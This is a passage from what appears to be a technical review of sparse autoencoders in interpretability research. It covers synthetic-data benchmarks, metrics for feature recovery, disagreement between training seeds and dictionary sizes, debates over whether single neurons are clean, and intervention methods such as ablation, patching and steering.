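Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, usually near 1. On average, 20 features were active. The researchers gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it had the right size and sparsity, which nobody could guarantee for a language model.

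The comparison covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps the 20 most active latents for every activation. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per activation across a batch, so some activations can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. The Matryoshka SAE uses nested dictionaries.

In the first experiment, every feature was active equally often. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. The best match in an untrained dictionary of this size would average about 0.35 by chance.

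The three failures occurred even though each activation has only one exact code of the right sparsity, given the true dictionary. This is because a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a spark of 101, far more than twice the number of active features. But the guarantee applies only to exact reconstruction. The SAE explains just two thirds of the variance, and many other dictionaries can apparently explain as much.

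Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. That might be right, but they didn't test it. It isn't obvious in advance, because the true number of active features varied between activations, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can accommodate that variation.

The second experiment made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in language. The most common could be active in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK now recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most common ones.

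These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. Under the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of the occasions on which a feature is active, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. TopK's poor score may therefore matter less if the aim is to explain typical activations. It is still a problem for anyone who wants an SAE to find something rare, such as a variable that is active only when a model deceives someone. The reconstruction score did not reflect the difference between TopK and the rest.

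### Adding correlation and hierarchy

The features in that study were independent, though their frequencies differed. *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, adds some of the structure that real concepts seem to have. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once.

To generate an activation, the benchmark draws one random number per feature from a bell curve, with correlations between the numbers. A feature becomes active if its number passes a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The benchmark then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A "golden retriever" feature, for example, could be active only if "dog" was active, and would be stronger when "dog" was stronger. Features with the same parent are never active together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and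 a bird. Finally, the benchmark adds up the active directions and a constant vector.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

### Two ways to score a match

With MMCS, one latent can count as the best match for several features. Suppose the true features are two perpendicular directions, u and v, and the SAE has one latent halfway between them and another perpendicular to both. The halfway latent has a similarity of 0.71 with each feature, so the MMCS is 0.71 even though the SAE has found neither feature.

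*SynthSAEBench* instead pairs latents with features one to one. It computes the absolute cosine similarity between every latent and every feature, uses a standard algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total, and reports the average over the pairs:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |dⱼ · fᵢ| over matched pairs (i, j),

where L is the number of latents and N the number of features. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, though it is an average of similarities. In the example, only one feature can have the halfway latent and the other gets a similarity of 0, so the score falls to 0.35. Dividing by the smaller number means that an SAE with 4,096 latents can score 1 by finding 4,096 of the features exactly. It loses nothing for the 12,288 it leaves out.

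A latent can also point in the right direction but be active at the wrong times, as the absorption example showed. The benchmark therefore treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles, and averages the F1 score over all latents. Several latents can be matched to the same feature here, so the benchmark also reports how many different features the latents match.

### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

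The two researchers trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed activations relatively poorly. As on language models, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

Logistic regression probes averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. They had labels for every feature, so we would expect them to outperform the SAEs. But each probe projects the activation onto one direction and applies a threshold, as a simple SAE encoder does for each latent. Such an encoder could therefore have detected those features almost perfectly, and the SAEs' training did not produce it.

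Matching pursuit SAEs had the opposite profile. They have no separate encoder, and choose latents one at a time. The first is the latent whose direction best fits the activation. The SAE subtracts that latent's contribution,

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − (d · rₜ)d,

and then picks the latent that best fits the remainder r, until it has used its allowance. These SAEs explained the most variance of the five designs but scored poorly on MCC and F1.

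To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. The other designs then explained less of the variance, as expected, but matching pursuit explained more, even though it recovered the features less well. It seems to benefit from accidental overlaps between features by picking whichever latent happens to fit the remainder. Someone who compared the five designs on a language model by reconstruction alone would have chosen matching pursuit.

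Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark, with 20 and then 100 active latents:

| Design | Explained variance, 20 / 100 active | MMCS, 20 / 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.64 / 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.31 / 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last here but came first in the benchmark's own results. The disagreement might come from the score, since MMCS averages over every true feature, or from the sparsity. In the benchmark's tests, many Matryoshka latents were never active at low L0, and an L0 of 100 is far above the true average of 34. A claim that one design recovers features best is incomplete without the score and the settings.

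TopK came first again, on data with correlation and hierarchy. This casts doubt on another of Korznikov and colleagues' conclusions, that TopK's success with synthetic features was an artifact of their simplified data. They inferred this from comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones on real activations, where TopK's advantage over its random versions was no clearer than that of other designs. But the features in real activations are not known, so that comparison could not measure recovery. It may only show that the usual scores fail to detect TopK's advantage.

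### Too few latents

An SAE can miss the true features for several reasons. One is feature hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated features because the SAE has too few latents to represent each one.

Suppose u is active with strength 1 in 30 per cent of activations and v in 10 per cent, always together with u. The SAE has a single latent. If the latent points along u, it reconstructs u exactly and misses v, for an average squared error of 0.10. If it tilts 22.5 degrees towards v, it reconstructs u slightly less well but recovers part of v, and the error falls to 0.059.

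Absorption and the merging of features that always co-occur both depend on a limit or penalty on activity. Hedging happens even without one, because squared error alone favours mixing some of v into the latent for u. The mixed latent would probably still pass most tests. Its similarity with u is 0.92, it is active exactly when u is, and a description of u would predict its activity perfectly. But steering the model with it would also add some of v.

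In *SynthSAEBench*, stronger correlations raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. However, hedging caused by too few latents can't explain Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment, in which the SAEs had a latent for every feature.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. For example, an SAE trained on the same u and v might have two latents but allow only one to be active at a time. The true dictionary, with one latent along u and one along v, then makes an error whenever both features are present. A dictionary with one latent along u and one along u + v makes no error, since each activation needs only one of them. The SAE therefore loses the direction of v because its L0 is too low. If both latents could be active, the true dictionary would also make no error.

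Too high an L0 can also cause trouble, as in Conjecture's SAEs with too weak a penalty, because the spare latents can fit whatever the others leave behind. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 true features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 per cent at a sparsity setting of K = 20 to 23.4 per cent at K = 50. But in the table above, every design recovered features better with 100 active latents than with 20, although the true average was 34.

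Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Conjecture looked for signs of the right settings that don't require access to the true features, such as the point at which latents begin to go permanently inactive. The signs worked on the toy data, but they looked so different on a small six-layer language model that the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found the right settings. For instance, no latents went inactive even in the largest dictionaries.

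### Rare features and imperfect encoders

An SAE can ignore a rare feature with almost no increase in its average error. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used an SAE that assigns groups of latents to different ranges of frequency. It recovered 100 per cent of the features when the ranges covered the true frequencies and 3.9 per cent when they were wrong. The true frequencies were known in this experiment, but researchers would have to guess them for a language model.

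The encoder can also pick the wrong latents even if the dictionary is right, as the earlier calculation with 3,200 features suggests. An SAE computes every latent's activity in one quick step, while slower methods search for the best code for each activation separately. Matching pursuit also searches activation by activation, but it recovered features less well than simpler designs, so a more powerful encoder is not enough. The probes' F1 of 0.974 suggests that the simple encoder wasn't the main obstacle on that benchmark. It may have mattered more in Korznikov and colleagues' data, where the interference was about twice as large by the √(K/n) estimate.

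### The same information on a different scale

Even a change of units can affect which features an SAE finds. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies the readout, the matrix that turns a network's final activations into logits and stretches some directions more than others. If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error on the logits as an equal error along the second. Training an SAE on logits will therefore favor accuracy along the first direction.

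To measure the effect, they made synthetic activations, each the sum of two of 16 random directions in eight dimensions, and stretched the activations by different amounts along different axes. The condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, and recovery is the average similarity between learned and true features after matching them one to one.

| Condition number | Recovery when trained on stretched data |
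|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.744 |
| 30 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.506 |

Undoing the stretch before training brought recovery back to 0.913 in every case, although the stretched and unstretched data contain the same information. In a separate comparison, correcting only the loss function raised recovery from 0.484 to 0.628, while undoing the stretch completely raised it to 0.818.

Whether undoing the stretch improves recovery depends on where the features are. When Xiao and Wilson generated the features in the stretched space instead, training on the stretched data gave a recovery of 0.836 and undoing the stretch gave 0.482. Recovery was best in the coordinates where the features were originally simple sparse sums.

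Their experiments concern SAEs trained on logits or similar output scores, while most SAEs are trained on activations from the middle of a model. But the difficulty seems more general, since squared error always depends on the scale of each direction. With synthetic data, the researcher knows which scale is right. In further synthetic tests, a formula based only on the training data correctly predicted in all 36 cases whether undoing the stretch would help. On language models, where recovery can't be measured, Xiao and Wilson used training data to predict how undoing the stretch would change how well the latents detect labelled concepts. These predictions were less accurate than assuming no effect.

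### What carries over to language models

*SynthSAEBench* calls itself a lower-bound test. Its data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so an SAE that fails there is very unlikely to succeed on a language model, where the hypothesis may be false. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that more realistic data would only make the task harder.

This is a persuasive warning but not a proof, because synthetic data can also be harder than real activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, one feature was active for every five dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so if 80 features were active at once, there would be about one for every 29 dimensions, and much less interference. A language model's features may also have directions that reduce harmful overlaps, as they did in the network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, whereas the synthetic features'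 directions were random. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model, so it's hard to say which task is more difficult.

Success on synthetic data is even weaker evidence. Conjecture's method recovered toy features almost perfectly but gave unclear results on a small language model, though the researchers later suspected that they hadn't trained those SAEs for long enough. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent just because some features became rarer. If a method can do so much worse after that change, there is little reason to expect its success to carry over to a language model, which may differ from the synthetic data in ways that nobody has thought to simulate.

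Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark resembles language models because it reproduces several known results, including the good recovery and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs, the gap between SAEs and probes, and the trade-off between precision and recall. This makes the benchmark more credible for comparing designs. However, the ranking of designs stayed much the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. If so many settings produce the same pattern, we can't infer from finding it in a language model which settings, if any, describe the model's features.

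They also make a stronger claim, that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training rather than in the hypothesis that features are directions. The experiments do show that SAEs can fail even when every feature is a direction, so an SAE's failure on a language model doesn't prove that the model's features aren't directions. But the experiments can't show that a real model's features are directions. Some of its variables might be curved surfaces or need several dimensions each, and then even an SAE with a perfect benchmark score would split them into pieces. A real model could also have such variables and be studied with an SAE that would fail even if every feature were a direction.

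The bottleneck comes partly from using 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which rewards hedging. The two researchers reply that SAEs on language models face the same shortage, and that a good design should find clean features anyway. That's a reasonable goal for designers, but with so few latents, the scores can't separate the effect of a poor training method from that of a small dictionary. Still, Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that a dictionary of the right size would not be enough.

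Synthetic activations also don't feed into later layers, so even perfect recovery of their features can't distinguish a variable that a model uses from one that it ignores, like b in the two-number network.

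## Training again with another seed or another size

Researchers can compare an SAE's dictionary with the true one when they build synthetic activations, but with a language model they can only compare it with another dictionary. An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recover the model's own variables, two SAEs trained with different seeds should find the same ones, and a larger SAE should find those plus whatever the smaller one had no room for.

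### The same data and a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, changing only the seed. Each had 32,768 latents, and both received the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match the latents of one SAE to those of the other. As in *SynthSAEBench*, they used the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared, and they called the rest orphans.

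A similarity threshold of 0.7 allows two matching directions to be up to 46 degrees apart, so a latent halfway between two perpendicular features would match a latent along either. But 0.7 is far above chance, since a random direction's best match among 32,768 others would average about 0.15 in a 768-dimensional space like this one. The exact threshold probably matters little here, because the similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low.

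Training with seven more seeds brought the total to nine SAEs, and about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in another run, only 1.3 per cent (0.58⁸) would have been missing from all eight. So some latents must reappear in almost every run and others in hardly any.

Many orphans are easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.1 and a vague description of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would not have found the first latent. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair because one description was good and the other poor. On average, latents shared by more SAEs had better descriptions.

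### Larger dictionaries agree less

In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. On Pythia, agreement fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. Agreement was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared on GPT-2, but used smaller ReLU SAEs.

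The effect of size is a problem for the hope that a big enough dictionary will list all of a model's features. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, since SAEs with long training and few active latents have worse absorption but agreed more.

Separate SAEs can also agree for the wrong reason. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another team match latents between layers of Gemma.

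### Consistency as a standard

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs and design SAEs to improve it. They measure it by pairing the latents of two SAEs and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached an average of 0.80.

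The average similarity can be high even when many latents don't count as matched. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold.

The standard is supported partly by results on synthetic data, where agreement between runs reliably indicated how well the SAEs had recovered the true features. On language models, higher agreement went with more similar descriptions. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability across seeds, but they want researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

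### More data changes the latents more than the scores

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models' activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

SAEs trained on less data often did about as well as the reference on the tests in *SAEBench*. Reconstruction was slightly worse at 5 million tokens and very close to the reference from 25 million. Absorption was often milder with less data, and automated interpretability scores showed no consistent trend. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did at 50 million.

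Two SAEs can therefore have almost entirely different latents and still get similar scores on most of the usual tests. If one of them had found the model's own variables, we could not tell which one from those scores.

The 29 per cent is harder to interpret. If two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds would share only 30 or 40 per cent of their latents, then training on 50 million tokens already gives close to the most overlap we could expect.

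Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually agree with one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows, if four conditions hold. Both SAEs must have the same objective, and their samples must converge on the same distribution. Training must come close to the best possible dictionary, and that dictionary must be unique apart from the order of its latents. Researchers can arrange the first two. If they did, and the SAEs still disagreed however much data they had, either training would be falling short of the best dictionary or several dictionaries would be equally good.

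Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the first of these. The SAE's loss has many local optima, meaning dictionaries that no small change would improve, and the seed determines which one training reaches. But there is evidence that some of the disagreement comes from dictionaries that are about equally good.

### Unstable latents in a shared region

With only two SAEs, a researcher can't tell a latent that rarely reappears from one that the second SAE happened to miss. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. This rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because the encoders don't have to agree. On average, a latent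 had a match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs.

Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the surface form of the text, and 39 per cent of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable latents with 88 per cent accuracy using only the descriptions.

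Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. To make up for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. This more than compensated (4 × 0.18 = 0.72), but the stable latents still mattered much more. However, these results are averages over ordinary text, so they give little weight to a variable that matters only in rare situations.

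Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of the unstable latents concentrate in a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones occupy, and that this region is similar from one seed to the next. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE did almost as well on another. The researchers conclude that SAEs often find the same region but divide it up differently.

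This can happen when part of a model's activation always lies on a circle in some plane, with every point equally likely. An SAE can place three latents in the plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and reconstruct any point on the circle exactly from the two nearest latents. Another SAE can place them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees and be just as exact and, on average, just as sparse. But the closest directions in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.5, so all six latents would count as orphans. Both SAEs have found a real plane, but none of the six directions has any special status in the model.

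In a synthetic experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that SAEs can recover the region that a group of features spans without recovering the individual features. The features had true directions, which the SAEs missed, so finding a shared region doesn't show that its directions are arbitrary.

### A sample from a longer list

An orphan could also be a real feature that the other SAEs had too few latents to include. If a model has many more features than an SAE has latents, each run may learn the most important features and a different selection of the rest.

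Paulo and Belrose's numbers would fit this account if, for example, 38 per cent of latents appeared in every run and each of the others had a 7 per cent chance of appearing in another run. Two SAEs would then share about 42 per cent of their latents, and about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents would be missing from all eight others. If the less reliable latents were random draws from a fixed list, the list would have about 290,000 entries, and each SAE would find about 20,000 of them.

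If SAEs sample from a fixed list of features, training more of them should eventually reveal no new ones, whereas different ways of dividing a plane could supply new directions indefinitely. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell with each new seed, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This is slight evidence against the sampling account, though nine SAEs are too few to settle it.

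The two accounts might each be true of different latents. Either way, instability alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningless.

### Stable mistakes

A feature that recurs across runs may still not be the model's own, because the runs also share the training text, the sparsity penalty and the form of the encoder, and any of these could produce the same mistake each time. The latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax in Heimersheim's example would probably appear with every seed, since the pattern is in the text. The "starts with S" latent that misses "short" might also recur, because absorption lowers the loss.

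Principal component analysis is an extreme example of a method that is stable but can miss some of the model's features. It finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and it gives essentially the same answer every time because it has no random start. But it never finds more directions than the space has dimensions, so under superposition it can't find all the model's features. The greater stability of SAEs with an L1 penalty could likewise mean that training them repeatedly produces the same wrong features.

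Some newer designs raise agreement by limiting what an SAE can learn, for instance by tying each latent to typical examples in the data. The more a design forces runs to agree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues used a less restrictive method, pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the extra training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

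Changing the training text is a more informative test than changing the seed, because the text is one of the things that could cause a shared mistake. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Cho and colleagues in which SAEs agreed more when they were trained on text the model had written. This fits Heimersheim's suspicion that outside text adds structure that isn't the model's, though a model's own text may also just be less varied.

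### What a larger dictionary adds

Changing the dictionary's size raises a different problem, because even a perfect small SAE couldn't match every latent of a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs of any size find units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, and used two of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

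Their first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the researchers call it novel. The error rises when the smaller SAE already represented that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. To avoid testing every latent this way, they treated a latent as novel if its highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma), because adding such latents usually lowered the error. The remaining latents could replace groups of similar latents in the smaller SAE. By adding the novel latents and then swapping in the rest, the researchers could turn one SAE into the next size up, with the error falling on average at each step.

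Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller SAE seems to have missed something about "make sure" rather than represented it more coarsely.

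Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller SAEs are incomplete, which is clearly true of them as descriptions of the activations. But a novel latent could lower the reconstruction error just because it fits whatever the smaller SAE left over, so it isn't necessarily one of the model's variables.

Stitching might also help explain why seeds disagree. If adding an orphan from one SAE to another of the same size improved the second SAE, the orphan would carry information that the second had missed, as the sampling account predicts. If the second SAE had only divided the same plane differently, the orphan would mostly duplicate information it already had.

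### Blue squares and Albert Einstein

Many of the larger SAEs' other latents were narrower versions of a single latent in a smaller SAE, a pattern earlier researchers had described as feature splitting. Some, however, resembled several latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Both would reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, but the larger SAE would be sparser. Its "blue square" latent would lie between the smaller SAE's "blue" and "square" latents and resemble both.

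To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on activations. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For example:

| SAE latent | Meta-latents that rebuild its direction |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Famous people; scientists and science; German; astronomy and space; electricity; a capital E at the start of a word |
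| Rugby | Ireland; sports leagues; sporting activities; words with an initial R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

The meta-latents had directions similar to those of latents in ordinary small SAEs. To test whether the descriptions fitted together, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The four wrong options came from random latents, so GPT-4o mini usually had to distinguish Einstein, for example, from something unrelated rather than from another physicist.

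The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. If that figure applied to the Einstein latent, the parts found by the meta-SAE would leave nearly half of the latent's squared length unexplained. The remainder could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

Even an exact decomposition would leave two possibilities. The model might have no Einstein variable and use "scientist", "German" and the rest separately, as with the colours and shapes. Or it might have an Einstein variable that later layers use to retrieve his birthplace, with a direction that overlaps with "scientist" because the two have similar effects on the text that follows. The meta-SAE would give the same result in both cases because it doesn't measure what later layers do with the direction.

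The experiments are evidence against a single right dictionary size, below which latents are too broad and above which they are too narrow. Larger SAEs both find new information and combine old information. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a size to suit the task, and they remain unsure whether a language model has a unique set of basic units.

### Planes and curves as units

If SAEs differ because they split the same plane into different directions, the plane may be a better unit than any direction in it. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* lists many such structures. Days of the week and months form loops in a language model's activations, historical years lie along a smooth curve, and colours in image models lie on surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. Mathematicians call such curves and surfaces manifolds.

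An SAE can only approximate a loop, using several separate directions. Gerasimov and colleagues summarise *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026), by Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, as arguing that a concept with several dimensions can have many valid SAE bases. On this view, we should expect different seeds to disagree. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives the example of a rabbit that occupies a few dimensions of an image model, with its ears in one part and its face in another.

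But two runs can agree on a subspace much more easily than on a direction, especially if the subspace is large. Every SAE with enough latents will "recover" the whole activation space, which is also a subspace. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found has an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. It might contain many small planes like the one in the example, or features along specific directions that the SAEs failed to separate. The claim that a model represents the days of the week as a two-dimensional loop is much more specific.

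Identifying a subspace also reveals less about meaning. Knowing that the days of the week lie in a certain plane doesn't show whether the model arranges them in a circle or in two clusters for weekdays and weekends. This is a reason to prefer manifolds to subspaces, but researchers usually need some idea of what varies along a manifold before they can describe it.

### Going back to neurons

Neurons avoid the seed problem because they are parts of the model and don't change when someone repeats the analysis. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped establish that view, now thinks it was mostly wrong (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 15 October 2026).

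One of the best-known mixed neurons, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes suppress it.

He found something similar in language models. One neuron seemed to respond to "pr", to web addresses encoded in base64 and to some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr". He thinks that a neuron often responds to one thing at first and later to related things, which he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron for "iy" might extend to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

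His broader evidence comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. He estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small offshoots, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is apparently either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so the figure for whole neurons could be lower. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81 per cent of neurons, and those two jobs might still be unrelated.

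Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. His 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent. Sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the earlier project found short explanations that captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. A neuron could have one main meaning and still fail that test if the explanation missed its offshoots and weaker activations.

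Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look mixed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they haven't missed anything, and that a neuron that looks harmless could do something quite different in combination with others.

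The complaint about definitions seems right. Someone who looks for a common theme in a neuron's strongest examples will often find one, especially if the theme can have offshoots. The V-shape account is better because it also covers flames and bullet trains and explains the effect of round shapes. A stricter test would score the description on new images, including ones that activate the neuron only weakly. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper. In a 30 October revision, reported by Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

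Earlier, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the same image model and found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover. This doesn't contradict the V-shape account, which concerns a neuron in a later layer, but it makes a general claim about neurons harder to defend.

Even if every neuron had a single function, the residual stream would still have superposition. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Anyone studying the residual stream would still have to separate overlapping signals. Balsam expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a model. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but for the residual stream, he favours methods that find whole subspaces.

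## Changing a feature to see whether the model uses it

Even if two SAEs agreed on every latent, that wouldn't show that later layers use any of them. To test this, researchers change an activation during a run and observe the output. Only this kind of experiment could reveal that the two-number network ignores b. But edits can also make an unused direction look important or a used one look unimportant.

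### Ablation, patching and steering

In ablation, researchers set a latent's activity to zero, or to its average, on inputs where it is active. If the model's output changes as predicted, the output depended on the latent's direction in those cases. Chanin and colleagues used ablation to find out which latent carries the first letter of "short".

In patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, they store an activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the inserted activation carries something that can determine the city. The model produced this activation itself, whereas setting an activation to zero can give it a value the model never produces. However, the inserted activation may never normally occur together with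 the other activations in the second run.

In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations at a strength they choose, often far above its normal level and for a whole conversation. If the output changes as expected, this shows that the direction can push the output a certain way. It is weaker evidence about normal use than ablation, because the model may never activate the direction that strongly.

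### Keeping what the SAE leaves out

When researchers change the latents from z to z′, they can edit the activation h by setting h′ = h + D(z′ − z). This keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, which would be lost if they replaced h with the new reconstruction.

Suppose the activation is h = (3, 1) and the later layers compute y = h₁ + 5h₂ = 8. The SAE has a single latent along the first axis, active at 3, so the error is (0, 1). Setting the latent to zero and keeping the error gives (0, 1) and y = 5, so the latent contributed 3. Inserting the edited reconstruction without the error gives (0, 0) and y = 0, which would wrongly suggest that the latent contributed all 8. An easy check is to run both methods without changing the latent. Then y stays at 8 if the error is kept, but falls to 3 if it is dropped.

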